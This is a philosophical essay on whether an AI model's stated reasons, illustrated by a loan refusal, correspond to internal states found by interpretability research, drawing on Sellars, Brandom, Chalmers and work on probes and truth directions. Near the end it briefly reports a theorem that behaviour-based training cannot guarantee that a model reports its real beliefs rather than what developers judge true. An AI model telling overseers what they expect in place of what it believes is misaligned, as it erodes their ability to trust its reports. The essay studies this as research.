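If a gas and the empty space inside an oven can both be at 500 kelvin, having that temperature cannot simply be having molecules of a certain mean energy. Temperature looks more like a role that different things can fill. Similarly, an engineer may label a box in a diagram "amplifier" without specifying whether it contains a valve or a transistor. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit called the state that the label describes the role state, and the state that fills that role the realiser state.

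One can distinguish realisation from type identity by changing what fills a role and checking whether the role is still filled. Someone who replaces the valve with a transistor still has an amplifier, so being an amplifier is not the same property as being a valve. Individual objects or events may still be identical; for example, this particular amplifier may be this particular valve.

Some philosophers have used roles to argue for a kind of identity. David Lewis held that a mental state is by definition whatever has certain typical causes and effects. If scientists find that a particular brain state has those causes and effects, that brain state must be the mental state. Lewis borrowed a technique from the mathematician Frank Ramsey for describing a role without naming what fills it. For version A, the description might begin, "There is a state X that arises when payments are too high for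 the applicant's income and the lender's limit, makes a refusal more likely, and helps to produce an answer when someone asks what payments would be acceptable." This description doesn't mention features or neurons, so researchers would then have to look for whatever fits it.

On Lewis's approach, "the thought" names whatever fills the role, which may differ between a person and a machine. Others use the same words for the role itself, which a person and a machine could share. The encyclopedia illustrates the choice with brittleness. Glass and biscuits are both brittle in that each has some property that explains why it breaks, but the properties differ. Either use seems fine if it is kept consistent. On both, finding out what fills the role does not show that the earlier description was wrong, just as an engineer who learns that a box contains a transistor was still right to call it an amplifier.

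### Succession

Often, though, a newer theory corrects the old concept, as Einstein's did with Newton's concept of mass. In Newton's mechanics, a body of mass m moving at speed v has momentum mv. In Einstein's, the momentum is mv divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, but at 60% of the speed of light, Newton's figure is 20% too low. Masses also add up exactly in Newton's mechanics, whereas a helium nucleus has about 0.8% less mass than its protons and neutrons would have separately. Nothing in Einstein's physics fills the role of Newton's mass exactly, but something fills most of it, and physicists can use the newer theory to calculate where the older one is wrong and by how much.

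O'Shea (2016), in *Comments on Robert Brandom's From Empiricism to Expressivism*, uses mass to explain what Sellars meant by a successor concept. The Newtonian and relativistic concepts have similar enough roles for both to count as concepts of mass. A model of the Newtonian concept can be built within relativity, and it shows both that Newton's laws are strictly false and why they are nearly true. Strictly, Newtonian mass does not exist, but physicists can also say that relativity revealed what mass had been all along.

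Sellars described the link between old and new terms as a correspondence rule. Christias (2018), in *On the proper construal of the manifest-scientific image distinction*, explains that for Sellars these rules redefine old terms by means of new ones. Many philosophers of Sellars's time held the opposite view, that the rules gave theoretical words a meaning by tying them to everyday words like "warm", whose meanings were fixed. Matsui (2020), in *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism*, adds that the old and new terms did not mean the same before the rule connected them. When chemists linked "water" to "H₂O", the meaning of "water" changed, because people could for the first time infer "this is H₂O" from "this is water" and vice versa.

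According to Christias, Sellars held that redefinition is legitimate only if the new framework could, in principle, take over every use of the everyday one, including its use in perception. People who had grown up with the new framework would report the molecular state of a hot stove as directly as others say "It's hot", and would pull their hands away just as fast. Sellars didn't recommend that anyone start now, because he thought there were sound methodological reasons to keep using ordinary terms when responding to what we see.

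People use explanations such as "it declined because the ratio was over the limit" to predict what the model will do with the next applicant, to tell the present applicant what to change, and to decide whether the lender should rely on the model. To replace such explanations, a concept drawn from the study of circuits would have to serve those uses at least as well, which is a demanding condition for mechanistic interpretability. A concept that takes a specialist several hours to apply to one prompt may improve these explanations, but it hasn't replaced them.

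A successor concept corrects the one it replaces. Some of the inferences people drew with the old concept turn out to be false, and the newer concept explains which ones. If people go on drawing exactly the same inferences as before, the newer science has found what fills the role the old concept describes, which is realisation.

Readers of Sellars disagree about whether a successor concept refers to the same thing as the concept it replaces. Dach (2017), in *The Ontological Privilege of Science*, quotes one of Sellars's more severe statements, that the common-sense framework is "radically false". Christias concludes that successor concepts cannot keep the reference of the old ones, because on Sellars's view science does away with the old objects. On this reading, succession excludes identity. Matsui thinks that science does away with the objects only as people had originally conceived them,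 and that the reference can survive, in which case succession could be how people discover an identity.

### The promissory note

Matsui's reading rests on an exchange between Sellars and the philosopher Hilary Putnam at a conference in 1973. Putnam asked the audience to imagine Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its lakes and clouds are made of another compound, XYZ, which nobody can tell from water in everyday use. In 1700, before anyone knew the chemistry, people on both planets used the word "water" in the same way and believed the same things about it. Yet Putnam thought the word already stood for H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth. He took this as an objection to Sellars, who explained the meaning of words by the rules for using them. If those rules are the same on both planets, it is hard to see how the word could refer to different things.

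Sellars replied that words for substances have what he called a "promissory note aspect". On Matsui's reconstruction, someone who said "water" in 1700 was in effect promising that a better account of the stuff would come, and deferring to it. They could do this without having such an account in mind, as long as they would have admitted that they did not yet know the nature of water and would have accepted correction. The successor framework, in which "water" and "H₂O" imply each other, fulfils that promise. Even if everyone on Earth had died in 1701, before that framework was developed, their word would still have referred to H₂O, because its reference depends on the framework that an ideal inquiry would reach.

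This explains how a concept can change its meaning while people keep talking about the same thing. But it relies on an ideal framework that nobody has, and for most words it is unclear what that framework would contain.

Matsui confines the account to words for substances and perhaps other natural kinds. He suggests testing whether someone uses a word like "water" this way by checking whether they are committed to the inference that anything with a different structure from water is not water, even if no one can perceive the difference. We can apply the same test to talk about a model's reasons. A second program might give the same answer as the model under every possible edit to the loan case, but do so by looking up each conversation in a vast table. If someone says that both programs declined because of the ratio, they are using the phrase for a role that shows in behaviour. Someone who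 hesitates to say this about the table is using "because" as something like a promissory note, since they let its meaning depend on what is inside the program.

Christias thinks that words for thoughts and other mental states are placeholders much like "water". Ordinary usage is probably mixed. Most people would be reluctant to say that the table has a reason, but few would stop saying that a neighbour has reasons if they learned that the neighbour's brain was wired unusually.

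### Elimination and the scale of reductions

Sometimes a concept turns out to refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that anything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes in the flames. They thought metals also lost phlogiston when heating turned them to powder. But the powder weighs more than the metal did: 24.3 grams of magnesium burn to 40.3 grams of powder. To explain this, some chemists suggested that phlogiston had negative weight. Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by proposing that burning materials take in part of the air, which he named oxygen.

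An old concept has a successor if something in the newer theory explains a fair share of what the old concept explained, in roughly the way the old concept described. Otherwise, the old concept is eliminated. Phlogiston was eliminated, even though oxygen took over the task of explaining combustion. Phlogiston was supposed to be in a metal beforehand and to leave it during burning, while oxygen comes from outside and stays. No substance in the later chemistry behaves enough like phlogiston for anyone to say that earlier chemists had been talking about it. The phenomenon that people wanted to explain, such as the burning of wood, survives in both cases.

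"Enough" and "a fair share" are matters of degree, and the philosopher Clifford Hooker built this into his account of reduction in 1981. On Nagel's account, one deduces the older theory itself. Hooker pointed out that this is impossible when the older theory is false and the newer one true. What one deduces, he proposed, is an image of the older theory, stated entirely in the newer theory's terms and under simplifying assumptions such as "the molecules take up no room". One then lays the image beside the original and sees how well they match. Bridge laws play no part in the deduction and only record which old term goes with which new one. Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers who had Hooker's approach in mind for psychology and neuroscience, described the results as a range running from smooth reductions to failed ones. A few examples, in rough order:

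| Older concept | What the newer theory offers | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Electromagnetic waves | Closely; people simply say that light is such waves |
| Temperature of a gas | Mean kinetic energy of its molecules | Well, with corrections for real gases and a law of entropy that becomes a matter of probability |
| Newtonian mass | Mass in relativity | Well at low speeds, badly near the speed of light |
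| Caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat | Transfer of molecular energy | Some of the mathematics of heat flow survives, but there is no fluid |
| Phlogiston | Combination with oxygen | Too poorly for any identification |

On this view, people call something an identity when the match is good and an elimination when it is very poor, but no exact point separates the two. This usefully corrects the idea that reasons must either be states of a network or not exist. Paul Churchland himself expected talk of reasons to end up close to elimination.

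However, the scale does not distinguish between two causes of a poor match. The old concept may have been wrong, as with phlogiston, or it may describe a role while the new one describes a particular thing that fills it. "Amplifier" matches "transistor" badly because some amplifiers contain no transistors and some transistors only switch things on and off, but people who used the word "amplifier" were not mistaken. The Churchlands were aware of this problem, and answered that temperature is also one thing in a gas and another in a vacuum, and that this did not prevent a reduction. Temperature can be reduced separately in each domain. For language models, that would mean one reduction per model or family of models.

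### Brandom's argument against identity

The American philosopher Robert Brandom argues in *Sortals, Identity, and Modality* that ordinary things are almost never identical with the things that science describes. His argument begins with the rules we use to count things. Words such as "cat" and "passenger" come with rules for deciding when we have the same one again, which Brandom calls criteria of identity. US Airways carried 59,809,367 passengers in 2010 but fewer people, because someone who flies to San Francisco and back counts as two passengers. The difference between "kitten" and "cat" is less important. Not every cat is a kitten, but both words have the same criteria of identity, so two kittens are always two cats.

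These rules also concern what might have happened. Suppose someone pours clay into a mould, forming a lump, Lumpl, and a statue, Goliath, at the same moment. A fire later destroys both, so they have existed at exactly the same times and places. But if someone had squashed the clay into a ball, Lumpl would have survived and Goliath would not.

Brandom's target is Sellars's principle that science is the measure of what exists. With one step that he argues for separately, the argument goes:

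1. According to Sellars's principle, as Brandom reads it, something in the manifest image exists only if it is identical with something that science can specify.
2. Identical things share all their properties.
3. Those properties include what would happen to a thing in other circumstances.
4. Kinds in the manifest image and kinds in the scientific image have different criteria of identity, so things of those kinds would survive different changes.
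5. Therefore things of the one sort are not identical with things of the other.

Given the first premise, it follows that the things in the manifest image do not exist. Brandom takes this as a reason to reject the first premise and accept that cats and statues exist.

Most of the dispute is over the third premise. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, from whom Brandom adapts the statue, thought that Goliath and Lumpl were identical but might not have been. This view requires exempting properties such as "would have survived squashing" from Leibniz's law. Brandom replies that such properties cannot be separated from the rest. Calling a coin copper implies that it would melt at 1085 °C, and calling something a cat implies that it would die without oxygen. He finds this idea in both Kant and Sellars. If every ordinary description has such implications, exempting them leaves nothing for identical things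 to share. Brandom concedes in a note that somebody might find another way to decide which properties count, but he thinks it would be very hard to justify.

Brandom's usual example of a scientific object is a sum of particles, which remains the same sum however widely the particles are scattered. *From Empiricism to Expressivism*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of the book in which Brandom develops the argument, gives the example of a lizard, which is not such a sum because it would not survive being scattered. Neither would a cell or a virus, and Brandom says that these are not sums of particles either. The argument therefore separates biology from physics as firmly as it separates common sense from science, and is hardly specific to persons and their reasons. Brandom also accepts the stranger result that no passenger is a person. A reader may think that a principle with this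 consequence is mistaken. Brandom allows for this, but says that rejecting the principle requires denying that ordinary descriptions have implications about what would happen.

Brandom's argument rules out identifying a thought in a language model with the exact list of numbers in the network's activations when it declined the loan. If one number had differed in its last decimal place, the list would have been different, but the model would still have taken the ratio to be over the limit. Researchers seldom identify thoughts with such lists. They are more likely to pick out activity above a certain strength in a certain direction, which would survive the same small change. The argument rules out an identity only where the two kinds would survive different changes, so it might not rule out a carefully chosen mechanistic kind. One difference is hard to remove, though. If training had begun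 from other random numbers, the model might have represented the same ratio in a different direction. If that would still have been the same thought, then the thought could have existed without this pattern, and the two are not identical.

### Replies to Brandom

O'Shea agrees with Brandom about what ordinary descriptions imply, but denies that Sellars needed the kind of identities Brandom attacks. Newtonian and Einsteinian mass obey different laws, so Brandom's argument correctly shows that they are not identical. But Sellars said that one succeeds the other, not that they are identical. O'Shea had earlier given the same answer to deVries, who objected that ordinary objects cannot be both appearances of scientific objects and identical with them, since an appearance is *of* something else and identity is symmetric. On O'Shea's account, the successor theory explains both why the old objects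 seemed to exist and what people were dealing with.

Christias replies that the relation is one of role to realiser. Terms in the manifest image specify roles, and science discovers what fills them. Brandom has nothing against looking for realisers, as long as nobody calls the result identity. But he uses one of Sellars's own arguments to object that this weaker reading gives Sellars less than he wanted.

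Sellars had used that argument against phenomenalists, who tried to translate talk about physical objects into talk about possible experiences. "There is a red apple on the table" would become something like "If I were to look, I would have a red experience." But that is true only if the light is normal, my eyes are open and nothing is in the way, and those conditions are also about physical objects. Nobody can state the reliable generalisations in the language of experience alone. Brandom argues that the same holds of physics and the manifest image. Something is a debt because of its relation to lenders, contracts and payments, which also belong to the manifest image. Ink on paper and magnetic traces in a bank's computer can both realise a debt, but someone using only the language of physics could not pick out the debts or state what reliably follows from having one.

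Christias answers that the manifest generalisations are less self-sufficient than this suggests. We need the theory of molecules, for example, to explain why the gas law fails at high pressure. So the role we start with is provisional. We look for what fills it, find cases where it breaks down, revise our idea of the role and look again. In his view, science is divided into levels because inquirers need them in practice, though not in principle.

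Brandom seems right about how people find realisers now. A researcher who searches a network for the state that represents an applicant's debt must already know what a debt is. What inquirers could do "in principle" is much harder to assess because, like the promissory note, it depends on a finished science. But Christias's point about breakdowns can be checked in particular cases. Suppose the model reliably declines applicants whose ratio is over the limit, except when someone writes the figures out in words. An account by reasons can only record the exception. If the mechanism explains it, say because one path in the network responds only to digits, the mechanistic account has corrected the account by reasons, as molecular theory corrected the gas law.

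O'Shea sees no logical obstacle to successor concepts, but doubts that they will replace everything in the manifest image, or even everything in biology. On his view, we have to find out case by case whether a given concept gets a successor. This leaves the question about an AI model's reasons open to evidence, which neither Sellars's principle nor Brandom's argument does by itself.

### What each relation claims about version A

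In version A, the applicant's ratio of 52% made the difference, and the model said so. The relations disagree about what else is true:

| Relation | What it claims | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of types | For this model, declining because the ratio is over the limit just is being in a certain kind of internal state | The same reason operates through a different kind of state when the conversation is in French |
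| Identity of events | This one episode of the ratio leading to a refusal is this one computation | The episode could have occurred without the computation |
| Bridge law | Some internal quantity is high exactly when the model takes the ratio to be over the limit, and its pattern of refusals follows from this and the workings of the network | The quantity is sometimes high when the model does not take the ratio to be over the limit |
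| Realisation | Some state or group of states does the job that the thought is supposed to do, and the stated reason is true exactly as it stands | The best candidate does only part of the job |
| Succession | The stated reason is roughly true, and a concept from the study of the network does its work better and explains the exceptions | There are no exceptions to explain, or the new concept cannot do the old one's work |
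| Elimination | Nothing in the network does enough of the job for the model to have had a reason | Something does a fair share of it |

Several of these can be true together. One computation might be identical with this episode and also be one of many possible realisers of the thought. But the same discovery cannot support both realisation and succession, because the stated reason needs correcting under succession but not under realisation. An eliminativist has to accept that the model would have approved the loan at a ratio of 30%, since that is part of how version A is defined, but denies that this dependence on the ratio amounts to the model's having a reason.

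## Whether reasons correspond to beliefs and goals stored inside a model

On the traditional view, which Davidson shared, having a reason requires a belief and a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) gives "belief-desire psychology" as another name for reason-talk. In version A, the model would have to believe that the applicant's ratio is over the limit and aim to keep to the limit, and this belief and goal together would have to cause the refusal. The identity thesis is most attractive if researchers could find both inside the network.

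### The case for identity

Representationalists such as the philosopher Jerry Fodor hold that to believe something is to have an internal state that represents it and that does a belief's work in reasoning and action. A goal is also an internal state that represents something, but its work is to move the agent to bring that thing about. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote an estimate that most philosophers of mind probably accept some version of this view about belief. The argument for identity then runs:

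1. A true reason-explanation names a belief and a goal that together caused the output.
2. Beliefs and goals are internal states that represent something and play certain causal roles.
3. The internal states of a language model are its weights (the connection strengths it learned in training) and its activations. Researchers can measure and alter both.
4. So if the model declined because it believed the ratio was over the limit and aimed to keep to the limit, some pattern in the network is that belief and another is that goal.

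The argument is easier to test on models than on people, because nobody can read every connection in a brain. It still needs examples of internal states that represent something and affect what the model does. The best-known example involves Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves. To find out how, the researchers trained probes, which are small, separate classifiers that predict some fact from a network's activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the probes could tell whether a square was black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7%.

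That shows the information was there, but not that the model used it. To test whether it did, the researchers changed a pattern in the activations that stood for a black disc on square e4 into one that stood for a white disc. The model then chose moves that suited a white disc. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks this strengthens the case that the network really has an attitude towards the proposition that there is a black disc on e4. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also finds the evidence for representations convincing, but leaves open whether they are beliefs.

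### Whether a network has separate beliefs

In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in "Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" that if human minds are networks of a certain kind, there are no beliefs. They began with propositional modularity, their name for an assumption they found in everyday explanations. People assume that beliefs are separable, so someone can learn that a shop shuts at five without much else in their mind changing. They also assume that beliefs are meaningful, so it is informative to group together everyone who believes that the shop shuts at five. Finally, they assume that beliefs act one by one, so someone with two beliefs that each give them a reason to leave now may leave because of only one of them.

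Ramsey, Stich and Garon then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. It had sixteen input units, four units in the middle and one output unit, so all sixteen facts were stored in the same 68 connections, and every connection could affect every answer. They thought it made no sense to ask which stored fact had produced a given answer, because the network had not stored the facts separately. When they trained another network on the same statements plus one more, its connection strengths differed throughout. Both networks could be said to believe that dogs have fur, but there seemed to be no pattern of connection strengths common to networks with this belief.

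They argued that if human memory works like this, nothing in people has the features that beliefs are supposed to have, and we should stop believing in beliefs, as we did with phlogiston. They did not claim to know that human memory works like this. A language model meets part of the condition, because it certainly is a network. The conclusion would then apply only to the model, and people might have beliefs even if models have none.

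One reply is that people can explain a model's behavior by its reasons without assuming that it has beliefs and goals stored inside it. Chalmers thinks a system can have beliefs and goals even if its design is not built around them. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that the way people ordinarily apply a concept helps determine what scientists should look for. When biologists discovered that kelp is not a plant, they looked for a natural group that included most of what people had been calling plants, rather than concluding that there are no plants. Likewise, if people readily say that language models believe things, researchers developing a theory of belief should at least look for a kind of state that would make this true, though they may not find one.

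This reply is limited, because explaining something by reasons does assume that considerations can act one by one, as they do in versions A and B. But that only requires the ratio and the remark to have separate effects in the present conversation, not that the network store each thing it knows in a separate place. So one can drop the assumption of separate storage and keep the part of propositional modularity that a true "because" needs, which is separate effects.

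Others argued that networks do have separable states. The philosopher Andy Clark pointed out that networks with very different weights can still sort their inputs into the same groups, as comparing their activations shows. Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already objected to appeals to activations, because activations last only while the network is processing something, whereas people keep their beliefs while asleep. That is a fair point about what a network knows in general, but it matters less in the loan case, where the ratio comes from figures in the prompt and the model needs to represent it only until it decides.

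Newer methods can also isolate a state that is spread over many units. Anthropic trained a sparse auto-encoder, a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a short list of active features, on Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the largest version had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at once, and just under half of them seemed interpretable. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively.

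For stored facts, the evidence is mixed. Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-J, an older language model, completes "The Eiffel Tower is in". Using a form of activation patching, they corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" and then restored the originals one place at a time. Restoring certain activations in a middle layer did the most to recover the answer "Paris", apart from restoring those just before the output. Researchers could then edit that layer so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The edit also changed the model's answers to related questions, so that it advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

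Although the edit looks very like changing one belief and leaving the rest alone, it seems to have changed something narrower, perhaps a habit of continuing certain phrases in certain ways. Chalmers notes that the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would also be able to complete that prompt. Chalmers adds that the method treats "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

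Even if a network has no fully separate beliefs, we can conclude that it has no beliefs at all only if nothing in it plays a fair part of a belief's role. A state that carries the ratio into the verdict plays some of that role, even if the model cannot use it to answer a differently worded question. Such a state would be a poor example of a belief, but it would be very unlike phlogiston, which does not exist.

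### Chalmers on propositional interpretability

Most features that researchers find correspond to concepts, such as *debt* or *Golden Gate Bridge*. Chalmers argues that concepts are not enough to explain what a model does. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a model might believe that members of some group are often denied loans, or it might have this as a goal. Philosophers call states such as believing, wanting or supposing something *propositional attitudes*, and Chalmers calls the project of finding them in AI systems *propositional interpretability*.

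In the loan case, features for *ratio*, *over* and *limit* might be active whether the model takes the ratio to be over the limit or not over it. They might also be active if the user had only asked the model to suppose that the ratio was over the limit. A list of active concepts would then be the same in all three cases.

Chalmers distinguishes occurrent attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from dispositional ones, which are usually inactive. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but isn't judging that it is. He suggests that a network's occurrent attitudes would be in its activations and its dispositional ones in its weights. The model's knowledge that 40% is two fifths would presumably be dispositional until it did the calculation, while its judgment about this applicant would be occurrent only.

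His proposed challenge for researchers is *thought logging*, which means building a system that takes in the facts about a network's computation and puts out a list of its attitudes over time. His own example is a chess program whose log records the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that moving the queen will win, the goal of making that move, and the move. An invented log for the loan case might read:

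- Judgment (confidence 0.98): debt payments are 52% of income.
- Judgment (confidence 0.99): the lender's limit is 40%.
- Judgment (confidence 0.97): the ratio is over the limit.
- Judgment (confidence 0.99): the user would decline.
- Goal: keep to the lender's limit.
- Action: decline.

A full log could be endless, because anyone who believes that the ratio is 52% arguably also believes every claim of the form "the ratio is 52% or X". Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or only those that match a search. But even a perfect log of attitudes could be the same for versions A and B, since the model might hold the same attitudes in both and act on different ones. To tell the versions apart, the log would need what Chalmers calls *reason logging*, which links earlier attitudes to any later ones they helped to produce. He also proposes *mechanism logging*, which would record the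 internal mechanism behind each attitude. A log with both would come close to showing, entry by entry, how the two vocabularies fit together.

Checking whether a model's reasons match its stored beliefs and goals requires a theory of which computational states are which attitudes. Chalmers finds two main ideas in existing theories, one based on information and the other on use. The first is that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with, as certain neurons fire when an edge is in view. The second is that a state represents whatever it leads the system to deal with. Interpretability researchers already rely on both ideas when they use probes to look for information and interventions to test use. Chalmers admits that nobody has anything near a complete theory, and that the information approach works better for perception than for abstract matters such as democracy. The use approach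 handles abstract matters better but often leaves several interpretations open.

Some methods can detect propositions as well as single concepts. Feng and colleagues (2024) trained probes to find names and countries in a model's activations, and another probe to find which name the model had paired with which country. Together, these let them read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The pairing can be detected because paired items share values in a particular part of the activation space. Pairing would matter in the loan case if there were two applicants, since the model would have to attach the 52% to the right one. But people had to decide beforehand to look for names and countries, so the method would miss any proposition that nobody had thought of.

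Chalmers thinks "belief" and "desire" may be too crude for AI systems. He is willing to replace them with "generalised propositional attitudes", which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat has a goal, such as a temperature of 70 degrees. The proposal avoids arguments about whether models have minds. But if the log's entries record generalised attitudes, they would not show that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense. Researchers would still have to work out how closely these attitudes match ordinary beliefs.

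### Four conditions for a belief

The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed a stricter test in 2024. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, set out its four conditions. Applied to a state that supposedly represents the ratio as over the limit, they are:

- **Accuracy.** The model's states of this kind should be true where one would expect the model to get things right. The state should usually appear when the ratio really is over the limit.
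- **Coherence.** The states should fit together. The model should not also represent the ratio as under the limit, or the payments as zero.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent things as true in the same way across subjects, so that whatever marks "the ratio is over the limit" as true also marks "Paris is in France" as true.
- **Use.** The state should help to produce the model's output.

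Researchers have spent much effort looking for a general marker of truth because it would work the same way for every statement. If one direction in a model's activation space separated statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false, researchers could tell how the model classifies any statement from its position along that direction. To look for such a direction, they feed the model statements labelled true or false, record the activations and train a probe to predict the labels from them. They then test the probe on new statements.

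Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe of this kind and had some success. In *Still no lie detector for language models*, Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the test with negations such as "Paris is not in Spain". A probe that tracked truth should also work on negated statements, but the probe, trained only on affirmative ones, failed. They conclude that such methods "fail to generalize in very basic ways".

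They also tested a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search, on LLaMA 30b, as *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* describes. Burns and colleagues (2022) had designed it to exploit the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. If the probe gives a statement the probability p and its negation the probability n, training reduces this quantity:

(p + n − 1)² + (the smaller of p and n)²

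The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is small when the probe is confident. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 score 0.0025, two probabilities of 0.5 score 0.25, and two of 0.9 score 1.45. But the formula has no term for truth. A probe that tracked what most people would say could score just as well, because most people who accept a statement reject its negation. Levinstein and Herrmann thought such methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models do have beliefs.

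Later results are better. Friedman and Duede report that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found a clear linear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. Probes trained on one set of statements worked on others, and interventions could make a model treat a true statement as false or the reverse. Bürger and colleagues then found that truth seems to involve two directions. One is general. The other is sensitive to polarity, meaning that its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. This could explain the earlier failure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the general direction has a strength of 1 and the polarity-sensitive one a strength of 2:

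| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in Spain (true) | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +2 | +1 |

A probe trained only on the first two rows can't separate the directions and may add them together. It would then get both negated statements wrong, while a probe that uses only the general direction gets all four statements right. So a probe may fail because researchers chose its training statements badly, rather than because the model lacks a representation of truth.

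Friedman and Duede say there is no consensus on whether this general direction amounts to belief. The results support its accuracy and uniformity, but Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on its use unclear. It is also unclear what the direction tracks. "True", "reasonable" and "widely believed by experts" apply to nearly the same statements in most datasets, so a probe could have learned any of them. Similarly, probes in the Othello work gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" or "yours" instead of by colour. The researchers may therefore have first attributed the wrong proposition to the model.

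Friedman and Duede's main worry is that a probe cannot distinguish belief from acceptance. The philosopher Michael Bratman used "acceptance" to mean taking something as given for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A loan officer may accept the income stated on an application because checking it would cost too much, without being confident that it is right. If the loan were ten times bigger, the officer might stop accepting the figure, even though the evidence for it would be the same. Acceptance depends on the stakes in a way that belief does not. To find out which one a model has, researchers would need to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and watch what the model does, but training a probe on lists of true and false sentences holds both fixed.

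*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that a model reports its beliefs, even if the feedback is always correct. In the paper's example, an AI reports the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Its developers cannot observe whether the sun was shining, so they cannot reward the AI for saying what it believes about that. An AI that says what its developers would judge to be true gets the same rewards in training as one that says what it believes. The theorem does not cover probes, because they use information from inside the model. But people have to label the statements used to train a probe, so it might also learn what people would judge to be true.

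### Representations without a settled psychology

Goldstein and Levinstein give the fullest argument that language models have much of what folk psychology requires. From the main theories of what makes an internal state a representation, they extract five conditions, and they argue that language models meet them all. The state must carry information about the world, and it must affect behaviour. The system must reason in patterns familiar from folk psychology. Its representations must mirror the structure of what they represent, as some models' representations of colours mirror the relations among colours. Finally, the state's ability to carry information must come from a process of selection, which for these models is training.

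They are more cautious about beliefs and desires, because nearly every theory also requires robust dispositions to act. A model acts mainly by producing words, so they ask whether those words are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing a goal. They find the behaviour of models in games suggestive but the evidence inconclusive. The paper therefore supports the view that something in the network represents the ratio, but leaves open whether the model believes anything about it. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further, arguing directly from what models can do, such as answering questions and making suggestions, that they have beliefs and desires.

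Representationalist folk mentalism combines representationalism with the claim that language models have beliefs and desires, or something close to them. Its critics hold that neither probing nor intervention has yet found the right kind of representation in state-of-the-art models. They think it is too early to accept the view, and they use the missing evidence to suggest what interpretability researchers should look for next.

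This objection is narrower than it sounds, because Goldstein and Levinstein do not claim that models have beliefs either. The two sides disagree mainly about how far the existing results generalise. Othello is a favourable case because the model does one thing, the board has a limited number of squares, and anyone can check whether a probe's answer is right. The model's representation of a disc on e4 only had to guide the next move, whereas a belief about an applicant's debt would have to guide a verdict, an answer to "How much lower would the payments need to be?" and a warning to a colleague. The Othello result does not show that a large model has states that versatile. The critics seem right about this, although a representation that serves one purpose is still a substantial start.

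### Goals

Researchers have studied goals much less than beliefs, partly because training a probe requires labeled examples. They can train a truth probe on statements they know to be true or false. To train a goal probe, they would need cases in which they already know the model's goal, which is what they want the probe to find. Chalmers says it is not obvious how to extend probing to goals without independent information about them.

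Goals are easiest to find when somebody has written them down. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that combine a language model with text files recording observations, plans and goals. Park and colleagues (2023) built a simulated town of such agents, called Smallville. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers to plan the party. It would be hard to say what those conversations had in common without mentioning the goal.

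Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that on most theories such agents have beliefs and desires. The agents also easily meet the demands of Ramsey, Stich and Garon. The sentence about the party is separate from the others in the file, it has a meaning, and deleting it would presumably stop the party without affecting the agent's other projects. If an agent said it had called on a neighbour because it wanted a good turnout, we could point to the line of text that recorded the goal.

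However, the line of text is outside the network. It influences the agent only because the language model reads it and continues accordingly, so we still have to ask what happens inside the network. A model might read "keep to the lender's limit" and follow the user's remark anyway, in which case its written goal would be a poor guide to the reason it acted on.

The closest research to a study of goals inside networks is about intentions. Friedman and Duede describe work by the philosopher Iwan Williams on two kinds of internal state. The first is a "function vector", which some models form to represent a task when a prompt contains a few examples of it, such as words followed by their opposites. Researchers calculate it by averaging the output of each attention component that matters most for the task and adding the averages together. The second is an output feature, which directly raises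 or lowers the probability of particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues traced such features in a model writing a rhyming couplet.

Williams compared these states with what philosophers expect of an intention. An intention should aim to make the world fit its content, resist reconsideration, and be consistent with one's other plans. It can concern the distant future and leave open how to achieve the aim. Williams concluded that the evidence supports some of these features but not all. For example, function vectors and output features can represent something abstract. A state that represents the current task is a reasonable candidate for part of a goal, since "apply the limit to the applicant" is also a task.

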